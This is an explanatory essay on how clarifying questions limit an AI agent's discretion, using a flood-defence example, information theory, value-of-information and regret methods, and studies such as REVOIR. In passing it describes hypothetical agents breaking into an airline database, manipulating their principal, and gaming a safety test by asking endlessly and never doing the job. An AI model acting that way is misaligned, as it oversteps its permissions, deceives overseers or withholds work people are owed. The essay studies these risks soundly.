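# Clarifying questions as a way to narrow an AI agent's discretion

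## What an order leaves open and what a question is meant to settle

A clarifying question is a question an AI agent asks a person before it acts, to learn which of several courses of action the person wants. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that gives it tools, such as a browser, a command line or a payment account, and lets it take many steps without a person approving each one. Its principal is the person or group whose order it carries out. Many different plans usually satisfy the same order, and the agent chooses among them. AI safety researchers have proposed clarifying questions as a way to give part of that choice back to the principal.

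### Why an order rarely picks out one plan

Even in ordinary speech, an order doesn't specify a full plan. Someone who asks a friend for coffee expects a cup from the pot or from a café. A sack of unroasted beans or a cup taken out of a stranger's hand would also be coffee, but the speaker doesn't think to exclude them. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, use this example to argue that more careful wording cannot rule out every unwanted interpretation, because no list of exceptions is ever complete. They borrow a joke from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores's 1987 book on AI, in which a person hears that there is water in the refrigerator, cannot find any, and learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. People cope because the listener knows the speaker and the situation, and either guesses well or asks.

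An AI agent may guess less well than a friend, and its tools make possible plans that would not occur to a friend. Schneier and Raghavan describe how the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. The agent opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, built a page that reproduced the fault and started a local web server to take measurements. It found the bug using methods Willison had neither requested nor ruled out. In one of their darker hypothetical cases, an agent told to book a seat on a full flight breaks into the airline's database and forces a reservation.

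Some of these plans misread the goal, and others reach the right goal by means that the principal would never allow. Both faults appear in a thought experiment from Arbital, an online encyclopedia whose articles on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) are largely by the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, an agent is told to paint all the cars on Earth pink. It could paint the cars white and light them so that they look pink. It could paint everything pink to avoid missing anything that might count as a car. It could also paint the right objects the right colour but run over the people standing in the way.

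Showing an agent examples of what one wants leaves the same ambiguity as telling it. In another of Arbital's cases, a system learns from photographs of camouflaged tanks, all taken on sunny days, and of empty forest, all taken on cloudy days. "Tank" and "sunny day" both sort the pictures perfectly. Yudkowsky suggests that the system should detect that more than one fairly simple concept fits and ask the user which one they meant. One question can separate the two readings here, but most orders leave far more than two.

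### Plans that fit, plans that are acceptable, plans that are open

Three sets of plans are easy to confuse: plans that fit the words of the order, acceptable plans, which the principal would accept if they understood them, and open plans, which the order and the answers so far leave the agent free to choose. Suppose an agent told to get coffee asks "hot or iced?" and the principal replies "iced", although they would have drunk a hot one without complaint. Hot coffee fits the words of the order and would have been acceptable, but after the answer it is no longer open.

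| Plan | Fits the words | Acceptable | Open after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an iced coffee at the café | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pour a hot cup from the pot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Take a stranger's iced coffee | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bring a sack of unroasted beans | Yes | No | No |
| Bring iced tea because the café has run out of coffee | No | Yes | No |

The answer helped by ruling out the beans. But it also ruled out a plan the principal would have accepted, and it did not rule out the theft.

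The definition of an acceptable plan includes the words "if they understood them", so a principal's approval of the third plan does not make it acceptable if they don't know where the cup came from. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* similarly separates two requirements: the agent has to find a plan that is in fact okay, and the user has to be able to verify that it is, through further questions if necessary.

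Discretion is the agent's freedom to choose among the open plans. Legal philosophers have argued about it for decades because judges have it too. Ronald Dworkin distinguished three senses of the word in his 1967 essay "The Model of Rules", and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate them. A sergeant ordered to form a team of his most experienced soldiers has discretion in a weak sense, because he must use judgment to apply the standard he was given. A baseball umpire has discretion in a different weak sense when he rules that a runner reached second base in time, because nobody can overturn the ruling. A sergeant ordered to pick any five men has discretion in the strong sense, because the order sets no standard for the choice. Others may still criticise his selection, but only by some standard other than the order.

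An agent choosing among open plans has discretion in the strong sense, because open plans are by definition those that pass every test the principal has stated. Clarifying questions are meant to reduce the number of such plans. One could argue that every order also carries an unstated standard, "do this in a way I would accept", and that the agent is therefore always in the position of the first sergeant. Schneier and Raghavan come close to this view when they propose judging agents by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. That standard is a sound basis for criticising the agent's choice afterwards, but the order and the answers are what limit the choice beforehand. If the agent acts before anyone reviews the plan, it also has something of the umpire's discretion, because some actions, such as felling a tree, cannot be undone.

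In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) made the legal idea of discretion measurable. They studied annotators, the people or programs that compare two responses from a language model and mark the better one. These choices are then used to train other models. Each principle in a set gets a score for each pair of responses: 1 if it favours one response, −1 if the other, and 0 if neither. When at least one score is not 0 and no two are opposed, there is consensus. The annotator then has no discretion, and Buyl and colleagues call a choice against the consensus arbitrary. When any two scores are opposed, there is conflict, and the annotator's discretion is "meaningful" because the choice decides which principle prevails. When all scores are 0, there is indifference, and the discretion is "unconstrained" because no principle in the set can explain the choice.

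If plans are treated as responses and the principal's stated wishes as principles, a choice among the plans an order leaves open is a case of indifference. Conflict would arise if the principal had said both "spend little" and "spare the farmland", and the cheaper plan used the farmland. Buyl and colleagues point out that indifference and conflict are hard to reduce together. Adding principles tends to lower indifference and raise conflict, while making principles more specific tends to do the reverse. A yes-or-no answer about one feature of a plan is like a very specific principle. It cannot conflict with an answer about a different feature, and it gives guidance only on its own feature.

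They also measured how annotators behaved on two public datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF, using 21 principles drawn from an earlier public consultation. The principles conflicted in roughly 15 to 20 percent of the pairs. Where the principles agreed, human annotators still chose against them in 28.9 percent of cases in HH-RLHF and 14 to 20 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF. These figures call for some caution because OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which response each principle favoured, so part of the apparent arbitrariness may be disagreement with GPT-4o's reading. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that a chooser with no discretion on paper will exercise none in practice.

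### The flood order

In a larger example, a principal orders an agent to "protect the town from flooding". The plans the agent could carry out differ in twelve yes-or-no respects, called features.

| Feature | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wall | The main defence is a wall | The main defence is a restored wetland |
| 2. Farmland | The works stand on private farmland | The works stand on land the town owns |
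| 3. Levy | Riverside households pay | All taxpayers pay |
| 4. Road | The riverside road closes | The road stays open |
| 5. Demolition | Some houses come down | Every house stays |
| 6. Diversion | Floodwater goes towards the next village | It does not |
| 7. Speed | The work ends before next winter | The work takes five years |
| 8. Trees | The old trees on the bank go | The trees stay |
| 9. Access | People can still walk to the river | A fence keeps them away |
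| 10. Labour | An outside firm does the work | The town's own staff do it |
| 11. Gates | The agent can shut the floodgates itself | Only a person can shut them |
| 12. Facing | The pumping station is brick | It is concrete |

We assume that each of the twelve features can be decided independently, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 plans, and that every plan fits the words of the order. Both assumptions simplify. Real features constrain each other (a wetland takes up more land than a wall), and some people would deny that knocking down part of a town protects it. But the assumptions keep the arithmetic simple and limit the problem to choosing among plans that do what the order says. The principal has enough attention to answer five questions.

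Before the first question, all 4,096 plans are open. Suppose the principal would reject any plan that sends water towards the next village or demolishes houses, and would accept all the others, though they prefer some to others. Then 1,024 plans are acceptable. The agent asks "wall or wetland?" and the principal, who prefers the wetland but could live with a wall, says "wetland". Now 2,048 plans are open and 512 of them are acceptable. The agent's discretion has halved and the principal will get the kind of defence they prefer, but an open plan picked at random is as likely to be unacceptable as before. Five answers of this kind, each about a different feature, would leave 128 plans open.

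### The hope that asking preserves obedience, and an early warning

Seth Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) gives the most direct statement of what questions might achieve. Herd proposes that developers give artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, one central goal: to follow its principal's instructions as the principal meant them. He calls this "do what I mean and check". The system would have to learn what people tend to mean by what they say, and check before it did anything consequential, but it would not have to learn what they value in any deep sense.

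Herd models the system on a good employee. When first asked for a set of reports, this employee repeats back which reports they will prepare, where the figures will come from and when the work will be ready. They ask before clearing the boss's calendar, even if they are certain that the boss longs for a holiday. If told to create a European division, they do not commit the whole budget to their own plan, however good, because any plan would open some later choices to the boss and close others. Checking is part of obedience in Herd's scheme because the system's goal covers what the principal has said, what they would say now and what they will say later. A plan that takes a decision away from the principal therefore counts against the goal. Such an agent would not fell the trees on the riverbank while the principal might still want to keep them.

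Herd argues that checking is useless unless the system is trying to comply, and he expects the scheme to work only if AI improves slowly enough for people to question, correct and rebuild it. He also concedes that a system that pursued "follow instructions" to an extreme might manipulate its principal towards the situations it preferred, even against orders.

Another difficulty is the amount of checking. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* describes, at its lowest level, a system with no understanding of human intentions. If told to cure cancer, it may offer plans that remove the cancer and kill the patient, so the user has to vet every side effect separately. A system that understands its user better needs fewer checks. In a discussion attached to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued that consulting a person on every medium-term or long-term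 decision would quickly become impractical. He suggested an agent that asks only occasionally, predicts the person's answer the rest of the time, and acts on the prediction. Yudkowsky answered that such a system might find a proposal that the person really would approve but that would kill them. Prediction saves the person's attention, but a correct prediction is no better than the answer it predicts. Asking questions also counts as caution only up to a point. Schneier and Raghavan warn that an agent could score perfectly on a test of unwanted behaviour by constantly asking the user clarifying questions and never doing the job.

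Yudkowsky had counted the chance to ask questions among the advantages of an AI that carries out limited tasks, provided it recognises when a situation is ambiguous. The same Arbital article lists querying the user as a subproblem and names the difficulties as "prioritizing what to query, not manipulating the user". His fuller entry, *user querying*, divides the problem into parts, which the flood order can illustrate. The agent has to flag everything that might be bad, but it may not register that the next village matters. The principal has to recognise a bad outcome when they see one, but may not realise what "diversion" would do to the people downstream. Lastly, the agent may drift, by design or by accident, towards harmful plans that the principal will not label as harmful. This can happen even if the agent is not hostile, because, according to Yudkowsky's *User manipulation*, an agent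 that takes instructions will by default forecast more success where the instructions are easier.

Herd's good employee raises none of these worries, because the boss can trust the employee to bring up the right things. But the agent that carries out the flood order gets only five answers about twelve features, so it must leave most of the features out of its questions. How much can five answers settle, and who controls what they settle, the principal who gives the answers or the agent that chooses the questions?

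## How many plans a given number of answers can rule out

Five yes-or-no answers have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns. Each of the 4,096 flood plans fits exactly one pattern, so the questions sort the plans into at most 32 groups, and the principal's answers pick out one of them. If there are 32 equal groups, each holds 4,096 / 32 = 128 plans. Otherwise, at least one group holds more than 128, and the answers may pick out that group. The agent can choose each question based on earlier answers, but the limit stays the same because there are still only 32 possible patterns.

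With n yes-or-no answers, an agent can sort N plans into at most 2ⁿ groups, so in the worst case at least N/2ⁿ plans stay open. The principal in the flood order has a question budget of five, so the residual discretion (the discretion that remains once the questions stop) is in the worst case a choice among at least 128 plans. Guaranteeing that only one plan remains would take twelve answers. A lucky question can rule out many more plans than the worst case suggests. If the agent describes one complete plan and asks "is it exactly this?", a yes rules out the other 4,095 plans, but a no rules out only the plan it described.

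### Why an even split is worth most

Information theory measures the difference between these questions in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of each pᵢ × log₂(1/pᵢ). If each of the 4,096 plans is equally likely to be the principal's favorite, the entropy is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. An answer's information gain is how much it lowers the entropy. Before getting the answer, the agent can calculate only the average, or expected, gain.

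For a yes-or-no question that the principal always answers correctly, the expected gain depends only on the probability p of a yes:

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

The question "Wall or wetland?" splits the plans in half and yields one bit of information. "Do you want a wall and a closed road?" leaves 1,024 plans after a yes and 3,072 after a no, and yields 0.81 bits on average. "Is it exactly this plan?" yields about 0.003 bits, because the answer is almost certainly no.

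*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing questions based on this result. The language model first generates a sample of candidate solutions and a few candidate questions. For each question, it works out what the answer would be if each solution were correct. It asks the question whose answers split the sample most evenly, adds the reply as a new requirement, and repeats the process with solutions that meet it. The method treats all solutions that meet the requirements as equally likely, because the solutions a model rates as most likely may not be the ones this particular user wants.

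The first test was a ten-round game of Twenty Questions about animals. One model answered questions about a hidden animal while another asked them and then ranked ten guesses. The score was 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if it was missing. With GPT-3.5-turbo asking, the average score after ten questions was 6.2 when the method chose the question with the most even split and 4.9 when the model simply wrote a question. The average fell to 4.1 when the method weighted the candidate animals by the model's own probabilities, which supports the decision to ignore those probabilities. With Llama 3 70B, the even split had a smaller advantage over simply writing a question, 6.3 to 5.9. In the first two rounds, GPT-3.5-turbo did slightly better than the even split by writing five questions and picking the one it judged best.

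The second test was closer to an agent's work. The model wrote programs from vague descriptions and could ask up to four questions about what each program should do. In a yes-or-no question, the model proposed an input and its output and asked whether the pair was right. In an open question, it gave an input and asked for the output. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed hidden tests on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and the harder APPS.

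| Model and problem set | Before any question | Yes-or-no, model's own question | Yes-or-no, most even split | Open, model's own question | Open, most even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, HumanEval | 44–47 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval | 70–71 | 79.6 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, APPS | 31–33 | 62.4 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, APPS | 35–36 | 62.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 87.2 |

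A few well-chosen questions can therefore help a lot. On HumanEval the stronger model gained little from the method, but on APPS it gained more than the weaker one. Both models are now old, and a current model may write better questions unaided. Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that worked examples can help a model solve even a clearly stated problem, so part of the improvement may not come from resolving ambiguity. The answers came from running a correct reference program, so they were never wrong or vague.

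The open questions did well because a question with more possible answers can draw out more information. If each of the five questions about the flood offered four equally likely options, the answers could sort the 4,096 plans into 4⁵ = 1,024 groups and leave four plans open. A single question could even list all 4,096 plans and ask the principal to pick one. Kobalczyk and colleagues reject such questions because the user would have to examine every option. They recommend a small set of answers that splits the solutions evenly, which saves the user effort but limits the number of groups.

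### Wrong answers

The arithmetic so far assumes that the principal never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that each answer is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others. An answer to a question that splits the plans evenly then carries 1 − H(0.1) bits, where H(0.1), about 0.47, is the remaining uncertainty about whether the answer was right. Each answer therefore provides about 0.53 bits instead of 1. MacKay's textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* describes the same situation in a faulty disk drive that flips 10 percent of the bits it stores.

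Five such answers lower the entropy of the flood order from 12 bits to about 9.3. Any of the answers may be wrong, so they rule out no plan for certain, but the agent is as uncertain as if it faced about 650 equally likely plans. An agent that took the answers at face value would still narrow the choice to 128 plans, but all five answers are right only 0.9⁵ = 59 percent of the time. In the other 41 percent, the plan the principal wanted most is not among the 128.

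An error rate of 10 percent is realistic for hard questions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 30 participants in one study and 82 in another. Participants departed from their own usual choice 10 to 18 percent of the time on average for controversial pairs, but 1 percent or less for the clear-cut pairs in the larger study. Asking participants to confirm each choice caught few of these changes, since they went back in under 2 percent of trials.

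These figures measure inconsistency, which is not quite the same as error. Some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons, while a person who misunderstands a question the same way every time looks consistent. If the principal of the flood order takes "diversion" to mean a traffic detour, they will give the same wrong answer however often the agent asks.

An agent can reduce random errors by repeating the question. If it asks three times and goes with the majority, the chance of a wrong result falls from 10 percent to about 3 percent, as MacKay shows. To check five features this way, the agent would need fifteen questions instead of five, and it would get all five features right about 87 percent of the time.

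Engineers have more efficient methods. The (7, 4) Hamming code, which MacKay also describes, sends four bits as seven. Each of the three extra bits records whether a certain group of the original bits contains an odd or even number of ones, which lets the receiver correct any single error. If the bits were answers to yes-or-no questions, an extra question would be something like "Do you want an odd number of the following: a wall, a closed road, felled trees?" A disk drive can do the equivalent calculation easily, but few people could answer such questions reliably.

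Mathematicians study a version of this problem as the Rényi–Ulam game, which is Twenty Questions with lies. Twenty honest answers are enough to find a number between one and a million, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Stanisław Ulam asked how many it would take if one answer might be a lie. Andrzej Pelc proved that it would take 25, and *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a shorter proof.

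A count like the one for honest answers shows why 24 questions are too few. With q questions and at most one lie, each number fits q + 1 patterns of answers, one with no lie and one for each place where the lie could fall. A million numbers with 24 questions would need 25 million different patterns, but there are only 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. Similarly, with five questions about the flood order, each plan fits 6 of the 32 patterns, so in the worst case at least 4,096 × 6 / 32 = 768 plans remain possible, six times the minimum of 128 for honest answers.

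### An agent that sees more features

The twelve features of the flood order came from a fixed list. A more capable agent would find more features to vary, such as which bank finances the work, where the spoil goes, or who can read the water-gauge data. If it sees 40 independent yes-or-no features, there are 2⁴⁰ possible plans, roughly a trillion. Five correct answers leave 2³⁵, about 34 billion.

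The answers still rule out 31 of every 32 plans, so the two agents have the same discretion if it is measured as a share of the original plans. The number of decisions left to the agent is a better guide to its influence. With 12 features the agent decides seven itself, and with 40 it decides 35. To leave the second agent only seven decisions, the principal would have to answer 33 questions.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) proves a related limit on communication in general. No method of exchanging messages can guarantee that N parties will agree on each of M tasks, within a margin of error ε, using fewer bits than some constant times M × N² × log(1/ε). With one principal and one agent, N is 2, so the communication that agreement may require grows in proportion to the number of tasks. This is again a worst case, and particular tasks may need less.

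### How much a person could say in a longer conversation

A principal with more time could answer more than five questions, but even without fatigue or delay, people can express only a limited amount of information per second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. For example, an expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable.

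The rate counts only differences that affect the result. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key harder does not. The figure of 10 is rough, because the measurements Zheng and Meister collected range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and up to 50 for recognising objects. They expect that even a direct brain-computer link would not raise the rate much, because the limit is in human thinking, not in the fingers.

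At 10 bits per second, a person could in principle express 36,000 bits in an hour, and the twelve bits of the flood order in little more than a second. For an order that small, the five-question budget and the yes-or-no format limit what the person can convey much more than the speed of human expression does. That speed begins to matter for larger plans. A plan written out in a million characters of ordinary English contains about a million bits, and the expert typist would need 28 hours without a break to enter it. An AI agent can write that much far faster, and for many orders at once.

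The realistic ceiling is probably much lower. Zheng and Meister drew on tasks in which it is clear what counts as correct, such as copying a text or solving a Rubik's cube. It is less clear when someone has to decide whether some of their neighbours should lose their houses. A person can press "yes" in a fraction of a second but may need longer to make up their mind.

### The argument from counting

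These limits support an argument that questions cannot remove an AI agent's discretion:

1. The principal will answer at most some number n of yes-or-no questions.
2. The answers sort the plans into at most 2ⁿ groups, so some set of answers leaves at least N/2ⁿ of N plans open.
3. As agents become more able, the number of plans they can carry out grows, while n does not keep pace.
4. An agent that is free to choose among many open plans has discretion.
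5. Therefore, for a sufficiently able agent, questions leave discretion behind, and more of it as the agent's ability grows.

The second step is arithmetic, and the fourth is true by definition. The first assumes two possible answers per question, but the argument also works with k answers, if kⁿ replaces 2ⁿ. The argument depends mostly on the third step. Features often constrain one another, so a new feature may less than double the number of plans. But a fixed number of answers could keep up only if the number of plans stopped growing altogether. The conclusion is only that questions can't remove all of the agent's freedom. They may still remove most of the plans, as they do in the flood example.

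One objection is that a single answer can state a general rule. The principal might say, "Nobody outside the town should be worse off, and leave everything as it is unless the flood defences require a change." That sentence covers features the agent has not mentioned, including some it has not thought of. It does not break the mathematical limit, because by the typist's measure a sentence of about 120 characters carries about 120 bits, more than enough to choose among 2⁴⁰ plans.

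Even a yes-or-no question can have this effect if the agent proposes the rule and the principal says yes. Such a question may split the plans very unevenly, with only a small group on the yes side. It is still a good question if the agent has reason to expect a yes, because the answer will then probably leave only that small group. Much of the information comes from what the agent knew about people beforehand. Kobalczyk and colleagues assume equal likelihood, which leaves out such knowledge, so the bound understates what a well-informed agent could achieve with a few questions.

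An agent has to interpret a general rule, so it ends up choosing among readings of the rule instead of among plans. "Nobody outside the town should be worse off" clearly forbids sending floodwater to the next village. It is less clear whether it also forbids closing a road that people from the village use, fencing off a riverbank where they walk, or giving the work to the town's own staff when an outside firm was hoping for it. Depending on how the agent reads "worse off", the rule may settle all three matters, none of them, or only some, which makes eight possible combinations.

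Methods of this kind involve interpretation. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, propose letting language models guide users in specifying a task, because users find it hard to put vague preferences into words and to foresee edge cases. The model asks the questions and infers from the answers what the user wants. In the animal game of Kobalczyk and colleagues, the model itself turned each answer into a requirement and judged which animals met it. In their programming test, each answer became a test that a computer could run, which left almost nothing to interpret. Such a test is more precise but less general, because it covers only one specific input.

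This reply only partly answers the objection. A rule gives the principal a standard for criticising the agent's choice. If the sergeant was ordered to pick the most experienced men, for example, a superior can criticise the selection by that standard. An agent that must justify how it interprets the rule has less freedom than one that can pick any of 128 plans without giving a reason. So the rule reduces discretion by more than counting yes-or-no answers would indicate, provided someone checks how the agent applied it.

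The other objection is that most differences between plans do not matter. The principal who gave the flood order objects only to demolition and diversion, so correct answers about those two features would leave 1,024 plans open, all of them acceptable. The argument from counting is correct about how many plans remain open, but in this case that number is no reason to worry.

The objection succeeds only if the agent asks about the features that matter. If it picked five of the twelve features at random, it would ask about both demolition and diversion only 15 percent of the time. If it picked five of 40 features and the same two were decisive, the figure would be 1.3 percent. Choosing the question that splits the plans most evenly does not improve these odds, because asking whether to use brick or concrete splits them just as evenly as asking whether to flood the next village.

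## Asking about what matters rather than about what is uncertain

The principal who gave the flood order would hardly mind a wrong guess about the pumping station's facing, but would mind one about the next village. To tell such questions apart, an agent has to estimate how much a wrong guess would matter to the principal. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have had a measure that takes this into account, called the value of information. For a clarifying question, it is how much better a plan the agent can expect to choose, by the principal's standards, if it learns the answer.

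### What an answer is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the calculation for agents built on language models. The agent starts with a probability for each thing the principal might want, and finds the plan with the highest expected value. For each possible answer to a question, it then works out how the probabilities would change, which plan would be best, and how good that plan would be. It averages these results, giving likelier answers more weight. The net value of asking is

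(expected value of the best plan after the answer) − (expected value of the best plan now) − (cost of asking)

Answering a question takes the principal's time and effort, which the agent subtracts from the question's value. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts when no question has a net value above zero.

Suppose question A is "brick or concrete?" Each answer is equally likely, and the principal would lose 1 point if the agent chose the wrong facing. Question B is "must the riverside road stay open?", and the agent thinks "no" is 90 percent likely. The principal would lose 100 points if the agent closed a road the principal needs, and 20 if it kept the road open needlessly.

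| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the answer | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Best guess without asking | Either material | Close the road |
| Chance that the guess is wrong | 50% | 10% |
| Cost if it is wrong | 1 point | 100 points |
| Value of the answer | 0.5 points | 10 points |

The answer to question B is worth twenty times as much as the answer to question A, even though A yields twice as much information. If each question takes 1 point of the principal's attention, the agent should ask B and choose the facing without asking.

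The value of the answer also depends on the 20-point loss from keeping the road open needlessly. If that loss were only 5 points, the agent would do best to keep the road open, at an expected loss of 4.5 points, and the answer would be worth 4.5 points instead of 10. Asking is less valuable when the safe option loses little. An answer that could not change the plan is worth nothing, even if the agent is curious about it. Leaving aside the burden of asking, a correct answer never has a negative expected value, because the agent can always keep its original plan.

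Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight choices and online shopping. In the games, identifying an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. Other agents asked a fixed number of questions, or kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold that the researchers had to tune for each task. The value calculation needed no tuning, and it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers set these points, so the agent did not have to judge how much more a correct diagnosis matters than identifying an animal.

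### Bringing regret down without learning everything

An agent can also choose questions without assigning any probabilities. Regret is how much worse the chosen plan is for the principal than the best available plan. Suppose the agent knows only that the principal cares mainly about speed or mainly about farmland, and that three plans would have these values:

| Plan | Value if speed matters most | Value if farmland matters most | Largest possible regret |
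|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Wetland | 30 | 90 | 70 |
| Low wall and small wetland | 80 | 70 | 20 |

If the agent builds the wall and farmland matters most, the principal gets 40 points instead of 90, a regret of 50. The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is the low wall with the small wetland. The principal can then lose at most 20 points compared with the best plan. A question is useful if its answer could reduce that maximum loss, and here a single answer about speed or farmland reduces it to zero.

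Regan and Boutilier (2012) used this rule to decide what to ask in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process is a model of a task in which an agent moves between situations by choosing actions, and each action in each situation earns a reward. Their program was given where each action led, but only a lower and an upper bound for each reward. It could ask whether a reward was at least the midpoint of its bounds, so each answer halved the interval for that reward.

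They compared two ways of picking the reward to ask about. One program always asked about the reward it was most uncertain about, which was the one with the widest interval. The other multiplied the interval's width by how often the reward would come up, either in the plan it currently favoured or in the rival plan that would make the principal regret that choice most. It therefore skipped rewards that came up in neither plan.

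On 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the program that weighted its questions this way reduced the largest possible regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. It asked nothing about most of the rewards and up to eight questions about a few important ones. When it finished, 67.8 percent of the original uncertainty remained, measured by the total length of the intervals. Asking about the widest interval removed much more uncertainty, leaving 15.6 percent, but reduced regret more slowly. The weighted program found a nearly optimal plan in fewer than 50 questions and needed the rest to prove that the plan was good.

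Regan and Boutilier also tested a program that divides computing resources between two servers as demand changes. The problem had 900 combinations of situation and action. After 200 questions, the regret was almost zero, and the program had asked about only 12 percent of the combinations. In both experiments, a computer answered the questions from the true rewards and made no mistakes.

An agent can therefore serve its principal well while knowing little about what the principal wants, if no good plan depends on what it doesn't know. A large residual discretion can then be harmless, as it was for the flood agent once it had correct answers about demolition and diversion. In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, the harmlessness also depended on how the program chose its plan. The answers left it free to choose a terrible one, but it always chose the plan with the smallest possible regret. Another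 program with the same answers could have done a great deal of damage.

### Why an agent would want the answer

Assistance games are a mathematical model of an agent that has a reason to choose well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced them as games in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot starts by assigning probabilities to the possibilities, and both players know those probabilities. Because the robot's reward depends on what the human actually values, the robot gains by finding out what that is and the human gains by teaching it, without anyone having to program curiosity or teaching as separate goals.

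In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the human and a staple 0.49. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that saw two paperclips would conclude that the human prefers them, perhaps strongly, and make 90, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that they have no strong preference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. The human's choice works as an answer because each player understands how the other will respond.

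Assistants can also learn to ask questions without being programmed to. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) describes simulated assistants trained on a reward they shared with a principal. When an assistant was unsure whether the principal wanted an object, it moved into the principal's field of view, and the principal stepped closer only if the assistant should collect the object. Ten people new to the research each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 alone. Their scores averaged 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 without it. The simulated worlds were tiny compared with anything a language-model agent faces.

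### REVOIR, a version for ordinary language

Solving an assistance game exactly is impractical when the possible goals are anything a person can express in words. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, approximate the solution with a method called REVOIR. To answer an ambiguous question, it uses a language model as follows:

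1. The model writes five guesses at what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to one, serve as probabilities.
2. It writes five clarifying questions. For each question it simulates the answer that a user would give under each guess, updates the probabilities, drafts a reply and rates the draft. The average rating, minus the cost of the exchange to the user, is the value of asking.
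3. It drafts the reply it would give immediately and rates that too. This rating, minus any cost of reading a long reply, is the value of acting. If the user can correct the reply, the method adds the expected benefit of a correction.
4. It asks the best question only if asking has the higher value. Otherwise it acts.

The calculation values only the next question, so the agent can stop asking too soon. Suppose the flood works can finish before winter only if the road closes. Finishing early is worth either 10 points to the principal or nothing, and closing the road does them either 6 or 30 points of harm, with even chances in both cases. The average benefit is 5 points and the average harm is 18, so the agent keeps the road open. Learning only that the benefit is 10, or only that the harm is 6, would not change that decision, but learning both would, for a gain of 4 points. There is a one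 in four chance of getting both answers, so the two questions together are worth 1 point on average, even though either one alone is worth nothing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method.

They tested REVOIR on two tasks. One uses ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which could refer to the 1947 film or a later remake. The other, ADAPT, is a text simulation of a kitchen with more than 230 objects. An agent cooks breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and its score is the percentage of preferences it satisfies. The figures below are for users whose preferences had not appeared in any training data or examples.

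| Agent in the kitchen | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask useful questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, shown other users' preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model told the user's preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

For users whose preferences had appeared earlier, REVOIR with examples satisfied 58.8 percent of them, compared with 44.1 percent for the fine-tuned model. In both groups it did 13 to 15 points better than that model with about a fifth of the questions. Good questions cannot fully explain the gain, because the agent that always asked had many more answers and still did worse. Knowing what other users liked added about seven points without adding questions. The table shows the best of four versions, which kept a separate probability for each preference.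 The versions that weighed complete sets of preferences did no better than ordinary prompting unless they had the examples.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used the film questions to compare REVOIR with a variant that maximised information gain instead of value but was otherwise the same. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, REVOIR's score for correct answers peaked at 0.55 after an average of 5.6 questions. The variant asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54. The difference in correctness is slight, but the user answered far fewer questions with REVOIR.

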